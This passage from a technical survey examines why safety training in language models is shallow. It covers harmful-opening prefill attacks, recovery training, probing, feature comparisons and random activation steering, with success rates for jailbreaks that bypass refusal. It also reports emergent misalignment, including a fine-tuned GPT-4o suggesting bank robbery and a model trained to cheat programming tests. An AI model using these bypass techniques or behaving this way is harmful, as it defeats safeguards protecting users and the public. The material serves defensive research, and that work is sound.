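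Other reasoning models seem to lose the refusal later. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), models with poor safety scores kept a refusal signal through most of their thinking and lost it in the last few tokens before the answer. Two better-aligned families, Phi and Qwen3's thinking models, showed little or no such drop. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) regenerated responses from successive points in the chain of thought to trace how the decision to refuse developed. It used only prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, so it can't show how common such prompts are. But it suggests that counting tokens from the start of the output is too simple a way to locate the vulnerable point, which may be wherever the model begins a new part of its response.

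### Why training might act mainly on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the responses a model is trained on. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer, so supervised training never teaches the model to recover from one. In RLHF the model learns from its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful answer that it would need to recover from. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making the first token very unlikely makes the answer very unlikely, even if the model would be certain to write the rest after that token.

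Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, developed a mathematical version of this argument. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete response $y$, and let

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big]$$

be the harm to expect after $t$ tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Each new token changes this forecast by $\Delta_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$. The changes average to zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already takes every possible next token into account. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale. Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared change,

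$$I_t=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2],\qquad \sum_t I_t=\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Harm}).$$

It is large where the choice of token makes a big difference to how harmful the response will be.

To see where training acts, start from the standard formula for the gradient of an expected score:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

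Now write $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ as its average plus all the changes $\Delta_s$. For a given position $t$, the changes before $t$ are already fixed when the model chooses $y_t$, and the changes after $t$ average to zero whichever token it chooses. Both drop out, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

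Each position contributes the covariance between the forecast $h_t$ and the direction of weight change that would make the chosen token more likely. If the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the response is, $h_t$ doesn't depend on any later token, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. Before the horizon, a position's contribution is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$.

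Young then considers a model that minimises $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]$ plus its KL divergence from the base model. This is the RLHF objective from earlier with $\lambda=1/\beta$. If $\lambda$ is small and each position has its own parameters, the KL divergence at position $t$ is of order $\lambda^2 I_t$.

Take a response with only two tokens. The model refuses at the first token with probability 0.9, and the response is then harmless. Otherwise, the second token is harmful with probability 0.8. The expected harm is 0.08 before the first token, and after it either 0 or 0.8. So

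$$I_1=0.9\times0.1\times0.8^2=0.0576,\qquad I_2=0.1\times0.8\times0.2=0.016 .$$

If the model learns to refuse with probability 0.99, these values fall to about 0.0063 and 0.0016. The second token is still as dangerous when the model reaches it, but the gradient for making it safer is ten times smaller. As the model gets better at refusing, it learns less about what to do when it fails to refuse.

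### What the gradient analysis assumes

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective. The two-token example doesn't bear this out, because the first token leaves the harm unsettled whenever the model doesn't refuse. The model rarely reaches the second token, which makes changing it less useful, but the KL charge for changing it shrinks by the same factor. At the exact optimum, the probability of a harmful second token would fall from 0.8 to

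$$\frac{0.8\,e^{-\lambda}}{0.8\,e^{-\lambda}+0.2},$$

or about 0.17 for $\lambda=3$, whether the model gets there once in ten responses or once in a million. The KL divergence of order $\lambda^2 I_t$ looks small only because it is an average over the model's own responses, most of which end in refusal at the first token. Qi and colleagues measured something different, the divergence on harmful text that the safety-trained model would almost never write itself.

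In rare states where the harm is still unsettled, then, shallow alignment would result from limited training, which can miss a rare kind of response just as it can miss a rare feature.

It is also unclear how early the harm is settled. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2's chat version continued harmfully 57% of the time, so the outcome was probably still open for many requests. Some of the variation may instead come from the model always continuing on some requests and never on others. Zhang and colleagues found refusal rates near zero in most models hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. If a model never recovers from such a state, the reward has no recoveries to reinforce. The harm is then settled only because of how the model currently behaves, and it would be settled later in a model that could recover.

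The assumption that $\lambda$ is small often fails in practice. For example, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 0 or 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to $\lambda=1{,}000$.

Transformers use the same weights at every position, so by the span argument, an update that changes the opening of a response also changes later states whose activations overlap with it. Young addresses this in an appendix, showing that the KL divergence can be above zero even beyond the harm horizon. Young predicts that this incidental change won't make the model more likely to recover. But the proof shows only that the change is uncorrelated with harm, and once the harm is settled, any change is uncorrelated with it, including one that makes refusal more likely.

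Some evidence suggests that safety training does carry over to later positions in a response. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method designed to resist jailbreaks in the prompt. The method also reduced harmful continuations from 49.6% to 21.7%, averaged over five models and harmful openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Bach and colleagues exaggerated the difference between a Llama 3.1 chat model and its base model during generation by penalising tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. Harmful continuations after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Like the result Jain and colleagues got by scaling up the weight update, this suggests that training had already pushed the model weakly towards refusal.

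Another possible explanation is that any strong disturbance might interrupt a harmful answer. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, replaced a model's activation at the start of its response with the average activation from harmless prompts, and the model went back to refusing every harmful request. However, the penalties Bach and colleagues applied hardly changed performance on most ordinary benchmarks, so they can't have been very disruptive in general.

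### Autoregressive consistency

Young's theory covers reinforcement learning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a model's tendency to continue in the same way as the text so far. In their explanation, once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts most of the rest, so it has little left to learn from training.

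In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's output score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If a later word has a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues assume that beyond some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$. It follows that

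$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\big\|_F< C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for } t>t_c,$$

where $C$ limits how fast the output scores can change with the weights. They prove that with a small enough learning rate, later predictions stay close to those of the base model throughout a run of fixed length.

The assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. In Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound becomes $C$, which would hold even if the model gave the correct next token almost no probability. The training signal from a token with probability 0.5 is still half of its maximum. The measurements therefore support a training signal that weakens later in the response, but not one that vanishes.

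Supervised training may have a simpler problem, which is that ordinary example refusals don't show the model how to break off a harmful answer. Every late token in them follows other words of refusal, so even a strong training signal there teaches the model only how to keep refusing. DPO's rejected responses do contain harmful text, but DPO can produce the intended preference by making only the first few tokens of that text less likely.

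When a response is already certain to be harmful but its next words are still hard to guess, Young's theory predicts no training signal, while autoregressive consistency predicts some. Bach and colleagues propose another cause, that gradients weaken at later positions because these depend on longer chains of earlier tokens. This seems less convincing for a transformer, because the error at every position passes back through the same number of layers.

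### Training models to recover

All these explanations suggest deliberately putting the model into bad states and training it to recover. In the two-token example, a developer could supply a non-refusing first token in half of the training examples. At a refusal rate of 0.99, the model would then be trained on the second token 50 times as often as if it generated every first token itself.

Qi and colleagues did this with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model learned to refuse straight away. The rest of the time, it learned to begin the refusal after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, so that it would stay helpful. The results for Llama-2's chat version were as follows:

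| Test | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised jailbreak text in the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Training on bad openings raised the KL divergence from the base model at later positions. It made the model only slightly less helpful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also helped against jailbreaks that leave the opening to the model, though less than against those that supply it.

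The harmful openings in this test were all well within the 100 tokens covered by training. Zhang and colleagues tried much longer ones on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained the same way. After 500 harmful tokens, this version refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused almost none. So the trained model could recover from states far deeper into a response than its training examples covered, but it did so only about half of the time.

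Lyu and colleagues varied where the harmful text appeared. They fine-tuned Llama-2's chat version in three ways, then tested it with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text either at the start of a response or partway through a refusal. The ranges show harmful continuations across these lengths:

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
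| Recovery from bad openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text within refusals | 7–21% | 3–6% |

With ordinary refusal training, the model was just as vulnerable after it had begun to refuse as at the start. Token position alone wouldn't predict this, because the model had already passed the decisive first tokens. Vulnerability seems to depend on whether the latest text resembles a state from which the model has learned to recover. Each kind of recovery training also helped with the other kind of test, so the effect was not narrowly tied to the training examples.

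Young's own remedy is an extra penalty for failing to recover. It applies to harmful partial responses from a fixed outside source, so the model's own refusals can't make them rare. Call words that begin a refusal recovery tokens. If the base model chooses one with probability $p_0$ at position $t$, then beyond the harm horizon the best trained model chooses one with probability

$$P^*=\sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}(p_0)+\mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\big),$$

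where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma\le 1$ makes it weaker at later positions. With $p_0=0.01$ and $\mu=5$, the model would try to recover with probability 0.60 at the first token. With $\gamma=0.99$, this falls to 0.06 by token 100. If the base model gives recovery a probability of only one in a million, the same penalty without any discount raises it to about 0.00015. So the penalty works poorly where the base model almost never recovers, which is where developers need it most. Young did not test the method on a language model.

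These remedies need examples of harmful partial responses, or a source of them, and developers can't write an example for every state a model might reach. Training on perturbed activations, covered later, tries to avoid this problem by disturbing the model's internal states directly.

### Whether late positions lack the knowledge or the habit

As with jailbreaks in the prompt, a model that continues a harmful answer may still recognise the harm. Kwon tested this by starting small open models' responses with harmful openings. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the opening reduced refusals from 100% to 3%. A linear probe on the last token of the request gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that the model now answered and 0.055 to harmless ones, so the model had recognised the requests as harmful. But the probe reads an activation computed before the response begins, which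 the opening cannot change, so the result does not show what the model represents later.

Interventions on the response itself are more informative. When Kwon added a harm direction to the activations over the first half of a short response, which included the harmful opening, refusals rose to 42%. Adding it over the whole response did no better, and over the second half gave only 6%, even at double strength. A stronger test used the average difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying. Adding this difference over the first half restored 74% of refusals on new requests, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same size, so the harmful opening had prevented the model from refusing without removing its ability to refuse.

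To find out how the opening does this, Kwon blocked the early part of the response from attending to it. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text. In the corresponding base model, which had no safety training, the same change reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. The opening's influence therefore comes mostly from the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which both models have. When blocking made the harmful continuation less likely, the share of the lost probability that went to refusal words was about eight times as large in the chat model as in the base model. Safety training thus seems to have left a slight tendency to refuse in these states, but one too weak to overcome the tendency to continue the text.

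Other studies suggest that information about harm becomes harder to find as a harmful answer goes on. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), the performance of a probe trained at the start of the response fell to slightly above chance after a compliant opening. The model may have lost the information, or it may only have represented it differently by then. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) found that a linear boundary separated harmful from harmless responses less well when the context contained many tokens of a harmful response.

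Zhang and colleagues found the same weakening when they looked at the last token the model had written. They then took the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them in the middle of the response. A linear probe at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in every model family they tested. In a separate test, the probe still caught nearly all harmful text at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens.

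This is strong evidence that models can recognise harm deep in a response, but it doesn't show that they do so all the time. The inserted tokens attend to everything written so far, so the model may be making a new assessment at that point, based on a large amount of harmful text. The probe also worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek reasoning model that seldom refused, which suggests that much of the ability comes from pretraining rather than safety training.

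Whether the models refused after the inserted tokens depended more on safety training. When Zhang and colleagues let the models continue from these tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens, while the DeepSeek model refused much less reliably. Ordinary safety training places refusals immediately after the same tokens, so it may have trained models to determine at that point whether to refuse. A related gap appears with jailbreaks in the prompt. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) reports that models attend more to the harmful part of a request when asked to classify it than when asked to answer, and that the instruction to classify moves their activations back towards those of harmful requests.

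Late in a response, models therefore seem to lack mainly the habit of checking again for harm, which ordinary training fails to teach. They can recognise harm at that point when prompted to look for it, and they can refuse once they start refusing. The inserted tokens can serve as a defence by forcing a check at regular intervals, and Zhang and colleagues report few false alarms on harmless tasks. But the check runs alongside the model and does not change its weights, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

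### Making use of the opening

If the first few tokens largely determine the rest, developers could also use them for an explicit safety decision. To protect against harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation, Ma and colleagues trained models to begin each reply by assessing what the user really wants, then decide whether to comply or refuse, and only then answer. In one version, the reward was based only on whether the model made the right decision in the last turn, which depended on whether the conversation came from a harmful or a harmless source.

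This version raised the average share of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn conversations from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. With the instructions alone, the shares were 66.3% and 71.8%. The models also refused many more harmless requests. On one test, the rate of these refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3. Part of the gain in safety therefore probably came from refusing more in general.

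Ma and colleagues then overwrote the decision to see whether it controlled the answer. When they set the decision to "refuse", even the untrained models became completely safe, much as the base models of Qi and colleagues did when given a refusal opening. When they set it to "comply", the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore made both the decision and the answer safer, although the reward did not depend on what the answer said.

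The protection still weakened later in the response. When harmful text followed a forced refusal, the trained Llama model stayed fairly safe after a few tokens and then became steadily less safe. The trained Qwen3 model was only slightly safer than the untrained one, and the difference disappeared with longer harmful text.

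## Whether training changes features that seldom fire

A model rarely reaches a state deep in a harmful answer because it usually refuses at the start. Other regions are rarely activated because the concepts they represent seldom come up. Researchers can test whether safety training changes how a model handles such concepts by comparing individual features before and after training. So far they have mostly followed the features that changed most, so the evidence on features that seldom fire is indirect.

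### Following a feature through training

The simplest method uses a single sparse autoencoder (SAE), usually trained on the base model. Researchers run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and pass both sets of activations through this SAE. They can then compare how often each feature fires in each model, how strongly, and on what text. This works only if the SAE's features still describe the fine-tuned model's activations reasonably well.

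The main alternative is a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. It is a single dictionary trained on both models at once:

$$\tilde h^{\mathrm{base}}=b^{\mathrm{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\mathrm{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\mathrm{chat}}=b^{\mathrm{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} .$$

Each feature has one strength $f_j$, computed from both models' activations, but a separate direction in each model. If its direction in the base model, $d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$, has a length near zero, the feature helps describe only the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning created it.

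A crosscoder gives each feature one activation strength shared by both models, so it can't directly record that a concept fires in one model but not the other on the same text. A single SAE can record that difference, but it has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning created.

### Old features on new inputs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance the SAEs left unexplained rose by only 7% to 8%, and most of that increase came from switching to chat text rather than switching models.

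This could simply mean that the two models' activations are nearly identical. To check, Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens where the cosine similarity between the models' activations fell below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the text. Even there, the SAEs' reconstructions were closer to the chat model's activations than the base model's activations were. But the active features differed, and the number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so the models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features remain usable but fine-tuning changes when they fire.

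They then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B by ranking features by how much more each fired on harmful than on harmless instructions. Only five features were in the top 64 for both the base model and the chat model. A weighted sum of the chat model's top 64 had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Removing that sum from the activations cut safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, roughly the same as removing the refusal direction. Removing a sum built from the base model's top 64 cut them only to about 70%.

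This is strong evidence that the chat model refuses partly by using features that existed before chat training, but weaker evidence that training created nothing new. A cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and an SAE with no feature for a new concept has to approximate it with old features. The result is also little evidence about rare features, because safety data contain many harmful requests and we would expect training to reach the features that respond to them.

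Averages over all features are even less informative about rare ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* trained Gemma 3 1B, already a chat model, on 2,000 examples of harmful requests. In a late layer, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.980, but the SAE feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.707. Training on mathematics problems gave almost the same figure, 0.708, so the change isn't specific to safety training. The SAE's thresholds may also exaggerate small shifts. If a feature fires only above 1, a shift from 0.95 to 1.05 changes its recorded strength from 0 to 1.05. Both similarities depend mostly on features that fire strongly and often, so a rare feature could change completely and barely affect either.

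The same study concludes that safety training disrupts features mainly in early layers, because it counted 30 disrupted features in an early layer and 10 in a late one. But its method lists ten features for every direction of change it selects, so the counts show only that it selected three directions in the early layer and one in the late one.

### Features that seem to appear in chat training

Early crosscoder results suggested that chat training creates thousands of new features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these were already in the base model. The standard crosscoder pays a penalty of

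$$\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|\big),$$

which can produce false positives in two ways. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the concept is still there. The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share. One shared entry with directions of length 1, firing at strength 1, costs 2. Two separate entries, one for each model, cost 1 each, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared one.

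To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each apparently new feature was present in each model $M$:

$$\beta_j^{M}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}-h^{M}(x_i)\big\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}} .$$

Suppose that whenever a feature fires, its concept is present at strength 2 in the chat model, but is present at that strength only 70% of the time in the base model. Then $\beta_j$ is 2 for the chat model and 1.4 for the base model, and the ratio of base to chat, $\nu_j$, is 0.7. A feature was counted as falsely new if this ratio was above 0.6.

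They also trained a crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest entries, about 100 per token on average. Splitting a concept now uses up two places instead of one, so the crosscoder has a reason to avoid it. The number of apparently new features fell sharply:

| Comparison | Standard crosscoder | False | Revised crosscoder | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
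| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

In the first comparison, the 134 remaining features are about 0.2% of the dictionary. Several concern refusal, including one that fires on requests for harmful instructions and another that fires on stereotypes, so refusal seems to have several triggers. About 40% of the new features fire mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which occur in every chat.

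Some of the false positives support the idea of feature drift. In the standard crosscoder, 109 pairs of entries, each with one entry per model, pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two entries fired mainly in different contexts, as if the chat model had kept the concept but used it elsewhere. Minder and colleagues note that even the revised crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new contexts.

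*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a single crosscoder to compare a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to that version, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed the weight of shared features. The models were not trained for safety, so it's unclear whether RLHF would also leave the set of features mostly unchanged.

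Crosscoders are biased towards finding that features specific to one model fire often, which makes them unreliable for comparing rare and common features directly. Minder and colleagues found that such features fire more often than shared ones, but because of this bias, the result may not mean that fine-tuning mainly affects common concepts. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also reports that features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and to mix several concepts.

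The bias probably comes from competition for space in the dictionary. An entry that removes 0.6 units of error from each of the two models reduces total error more than one that removes 1.0 from the chat model alone. A feature specific to one model therefore has to fire more often to be included. If safety training created a rare feature, a crosscoder would be especially likely to leave it out.

### A toxic persona feature

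The best evidence that training can change a seldom-active feature comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of 6,000 bad examples each, such as insecure code or incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance. They asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the bad datasets caused such answers. For example, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct versions of the datasets didn't cause such answers.

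To find out why, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining data. They applied it to the chat model before and after the bad training and ranked features by how much their average activation on the 44 questions rose. They then tested whether adding or subtracting each of the top 1,000 features changed the model's behaviour, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

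The most powerful feature was the "toxic persona". It fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on jailbreaks in chats, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main comparison.

The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which gave no misaligned answers to the same questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

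Training on good data quickly reversed most of the effect. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. It also lowered the activation of the toxic persona feature, but not to its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

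The feature probably fires rarely in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues compared 15,000 jailbreak prompts with 15,000 ordinary instructions and found the feature barely active on the ordinary ones. They measured how strongly it fires rather than how often, but only 64 of the SAE's 2.1 million features are active on each token, so the average feature fires on about one token in 33,000.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that gradient updates are weak for rare features, because that argument concerns how a layer responds to a feature that is already active. The directions a layer writes depend on the error signals, which can point along a feature that no training activation contained. A result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, the model predicted every set of incorrect advice better and almost every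 set of correct advice worse. Training on bad advice could therefore reduce the loss by making common questions activate a rare feature.

So training on common inputs can change when a rare feature fires, but it may not change what the model does once the feature is active. This matters because safety training mostly needs to weaken such features or their effects. If a toxic feature is already inactive on the training examples, gradient descent can do little to weaken it or change how the model responds to it. A jailbreak that activates the feature might then bring back the old behaviour. The retraining on good data doesn't settle whether this happens, because the bad training had made the feature active on ordinary questions, which gave the good examples something to correct.

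Earlier safety training reduced misalignment in only some of the experiments. In the supervised experiments, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the standard version. In the reinforcement learning experiments on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it.

We also can't tell how typical the toxic persona feature is. Wang and colleagues looked for features that had risen, so they would have missed any rare features that stayed the same. The toxic persona feature hardly rose after training on human-written data, even when the data contained insecure code or wrong answers to mathematics questions, so the effect may depend on the kind of bad data.

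A larger change inside a model doesn't always mean worse behaviour. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven broad directions, including honesty and power-seeking, in four open models. Most of the change lay along one combination of these directions. Two Llama models had moved about equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. A monitor using all seven directions identified misaligned models more reliably than one using SAE features, including on training datasets that weren't used to build it.

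### Grouping features by how often they fire

A more direct test would group features by how often they fire before safety training, then compare how much training changes each group. Researchers would need to measure changes in both firing and causal effect. For a feature $i$ in model $M$, the effect on refusal could be

$$E_i^{M}=\mathbb{E}_{x:\,f_i(x)>0}\big[\ell^{M}(x)-\ell^{M}_{-i}(x)\big],$$

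where $\ell^M(x)$ is the log-odds that the model refuses input $x$, and $\ell^M_{-i}(x)$ is the same quantity after deleting the feature from the activations. The average covers only inputs on which the feature fires, so a rare feature doesn't look unimportant merely because it is rare. If safety training reaches rare features poorly, the change in $E_i$ should shrink from the common groups to the rare ones.

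Researchers would have to compare features related to harm, because an unchanged feature for a London borough would not mean that safety training had failed. They should also group features by how often they fire in ordinary text and, separately, in the safety data. To separate the effects of safety training from those of fine-tuning in general, they would need a control model trained on the same amount of harmless data.

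The test could also help explain why a model complies with an unusual harmful request. If a rare harm feature fires but has no more effect on refusal than it had before training, training probably changed little about how the model uses that feature. If training made the feature promote refusal, either the request didn't activate it or something else overrode its effect.

A brief search found no study that tests this for safety training. The closest match concerns pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs on three small models before and after pruning and divided the original features into fifths by firing rate. They counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in the pruned model's dictionary. After they removed the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of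 the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell with each step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent.

Pruning doesn't teach a model anything, so we shouldn't expect the same pattern from safety training. Part of the pruning result may also come from the method. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the features matched. Between the original and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% matched, apparently because both SAEs began from the same starting point. A feature that seldom fires receives few updates during SAE training, so it may stay close to where it started in both SAEs. Rare features would then seem to survive pruning even if the model had changed.

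Borobia and colleagues also deleted individual features to see how much the model's output changed. The features that matched best had no more effect than those that matched worst. A test of safety training should therefore use one fixed dictionary for both models and not treat a stable direction as evidence of a stable effect.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Even a well-designed test would depend on SAEs, which lack features for many rare concepts, as Templeton and colleagues found. Some of the rare features that SAEs do contain may be artefacts. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early study of a small SAE, more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features responded to the same direction in the activations, and 95% of them fired together on one input, so a group like this would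 be one feature counted many times.

Dictionaries can also make concepts look rarer or more common than they are. If an SAE splits a concept that appears on 1% of tokens into ten entries, each may fire on only 0.1%, and the common concept will look like ten rare ones. If an SAE merges a rare concept with a common one, the rare concept will look more common, and a change in the common concept can look like a change in both. For example, an entry might fire 990 times for a common concept and 10 times for a rare one. If both are equally strong and training strengthens only the common concept, by 50%, the entry's average strength rises by about 49.5%, and the rare concept seems to have changed too. Larger dictionaries may reduce merging. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the share of disrupted late-layer features that seemed irrelevant to safety training fell from 40%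 to 10% as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 262,000 features, but each percentage is based on only ten features.

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can matter as much as the part it reconstructs. Minder and colleagues replaced different parts of the base model's activations with those of the chat model and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over full responses, replacing the part that their dictionary, a crosscoder, reconstructed closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and replacing only the reconstruction error closed slightly more. In the first nine tokens, replacing the reconstructed part closed 78% of the gap, much more than replacing the error did. Feature comparisons may therefore be least complete later in a response, where safety training also seems to be weakest.

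Finally, detecting a change in a rare feature takes a great deal of text. A feature that fires once in a million tokens will appear about ten times in ten million. If training doubled that rate, it would appear about twenty times, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers could use text chosen to activate the feature, but only if they already knew what it represents. If the dictionary has no entry for a rare concept, any change in how the model handles that concept is hidden in the reconstruction error, so the region will look unchanged even if training altered it.

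## Whether refusal survives pushes in arbitrary directions

Steering can test refusal without researchers first having to find the relevant features, as they must when comparing features before and after training. They add a vector to a model's activations while it runs and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. This can put the model into states that ordinary text may never produce, including states far from anything in its safety training. In several open models, adding random vectors makes refusal fail on a small share of requests, but gaps in safety training are probably not the main reason.

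### How far a random push moves an activation

Steering replaces the activation $x$ at one layer with

$$x'=x+\alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The same $\alpha$ could be overwhelming in one layer and negligible in another, because activations differ greatly in length. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, therefore set $\alpha=c\,\mu_\ell$, where $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at layer $\ell$ and $c$ is a number they chose.

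A random $v$ is nearly perpendicular to any direction picked in advance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between $v$ and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. Llama-3.1-8B's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$, or 0.016. Only about one random vector in 700 has a cosine with the refusal direction above 0.05 or below −0.05.

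The push is still large. Suppose $c=0.75$ and $x$ has average length. Since $v$ is almost perpendicular to $x$, the new activation is $\sqrt{1+0.75^2}=1.25$ times as long as $x$ and points about 37 degrees away from it. Llama and Qwen models rescale activations to a standard length before each attention or MLP step, so the original activation, including any refusal signal, shrinks to roughly 80% of its former size. A push can therefore weaken refusal even if it has no component along the refusal direction.

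A random push also enters rarely activated regions if these are defined by directions along which activations hardly vary. The push moves the activation by a similar amount along every direction, about 0.012 of the average activation length in this example. If ordinary text varies the activation by only 0.002 of that length along one of these directions, the push moves it six times as far.

### Random vectors and harmful requests

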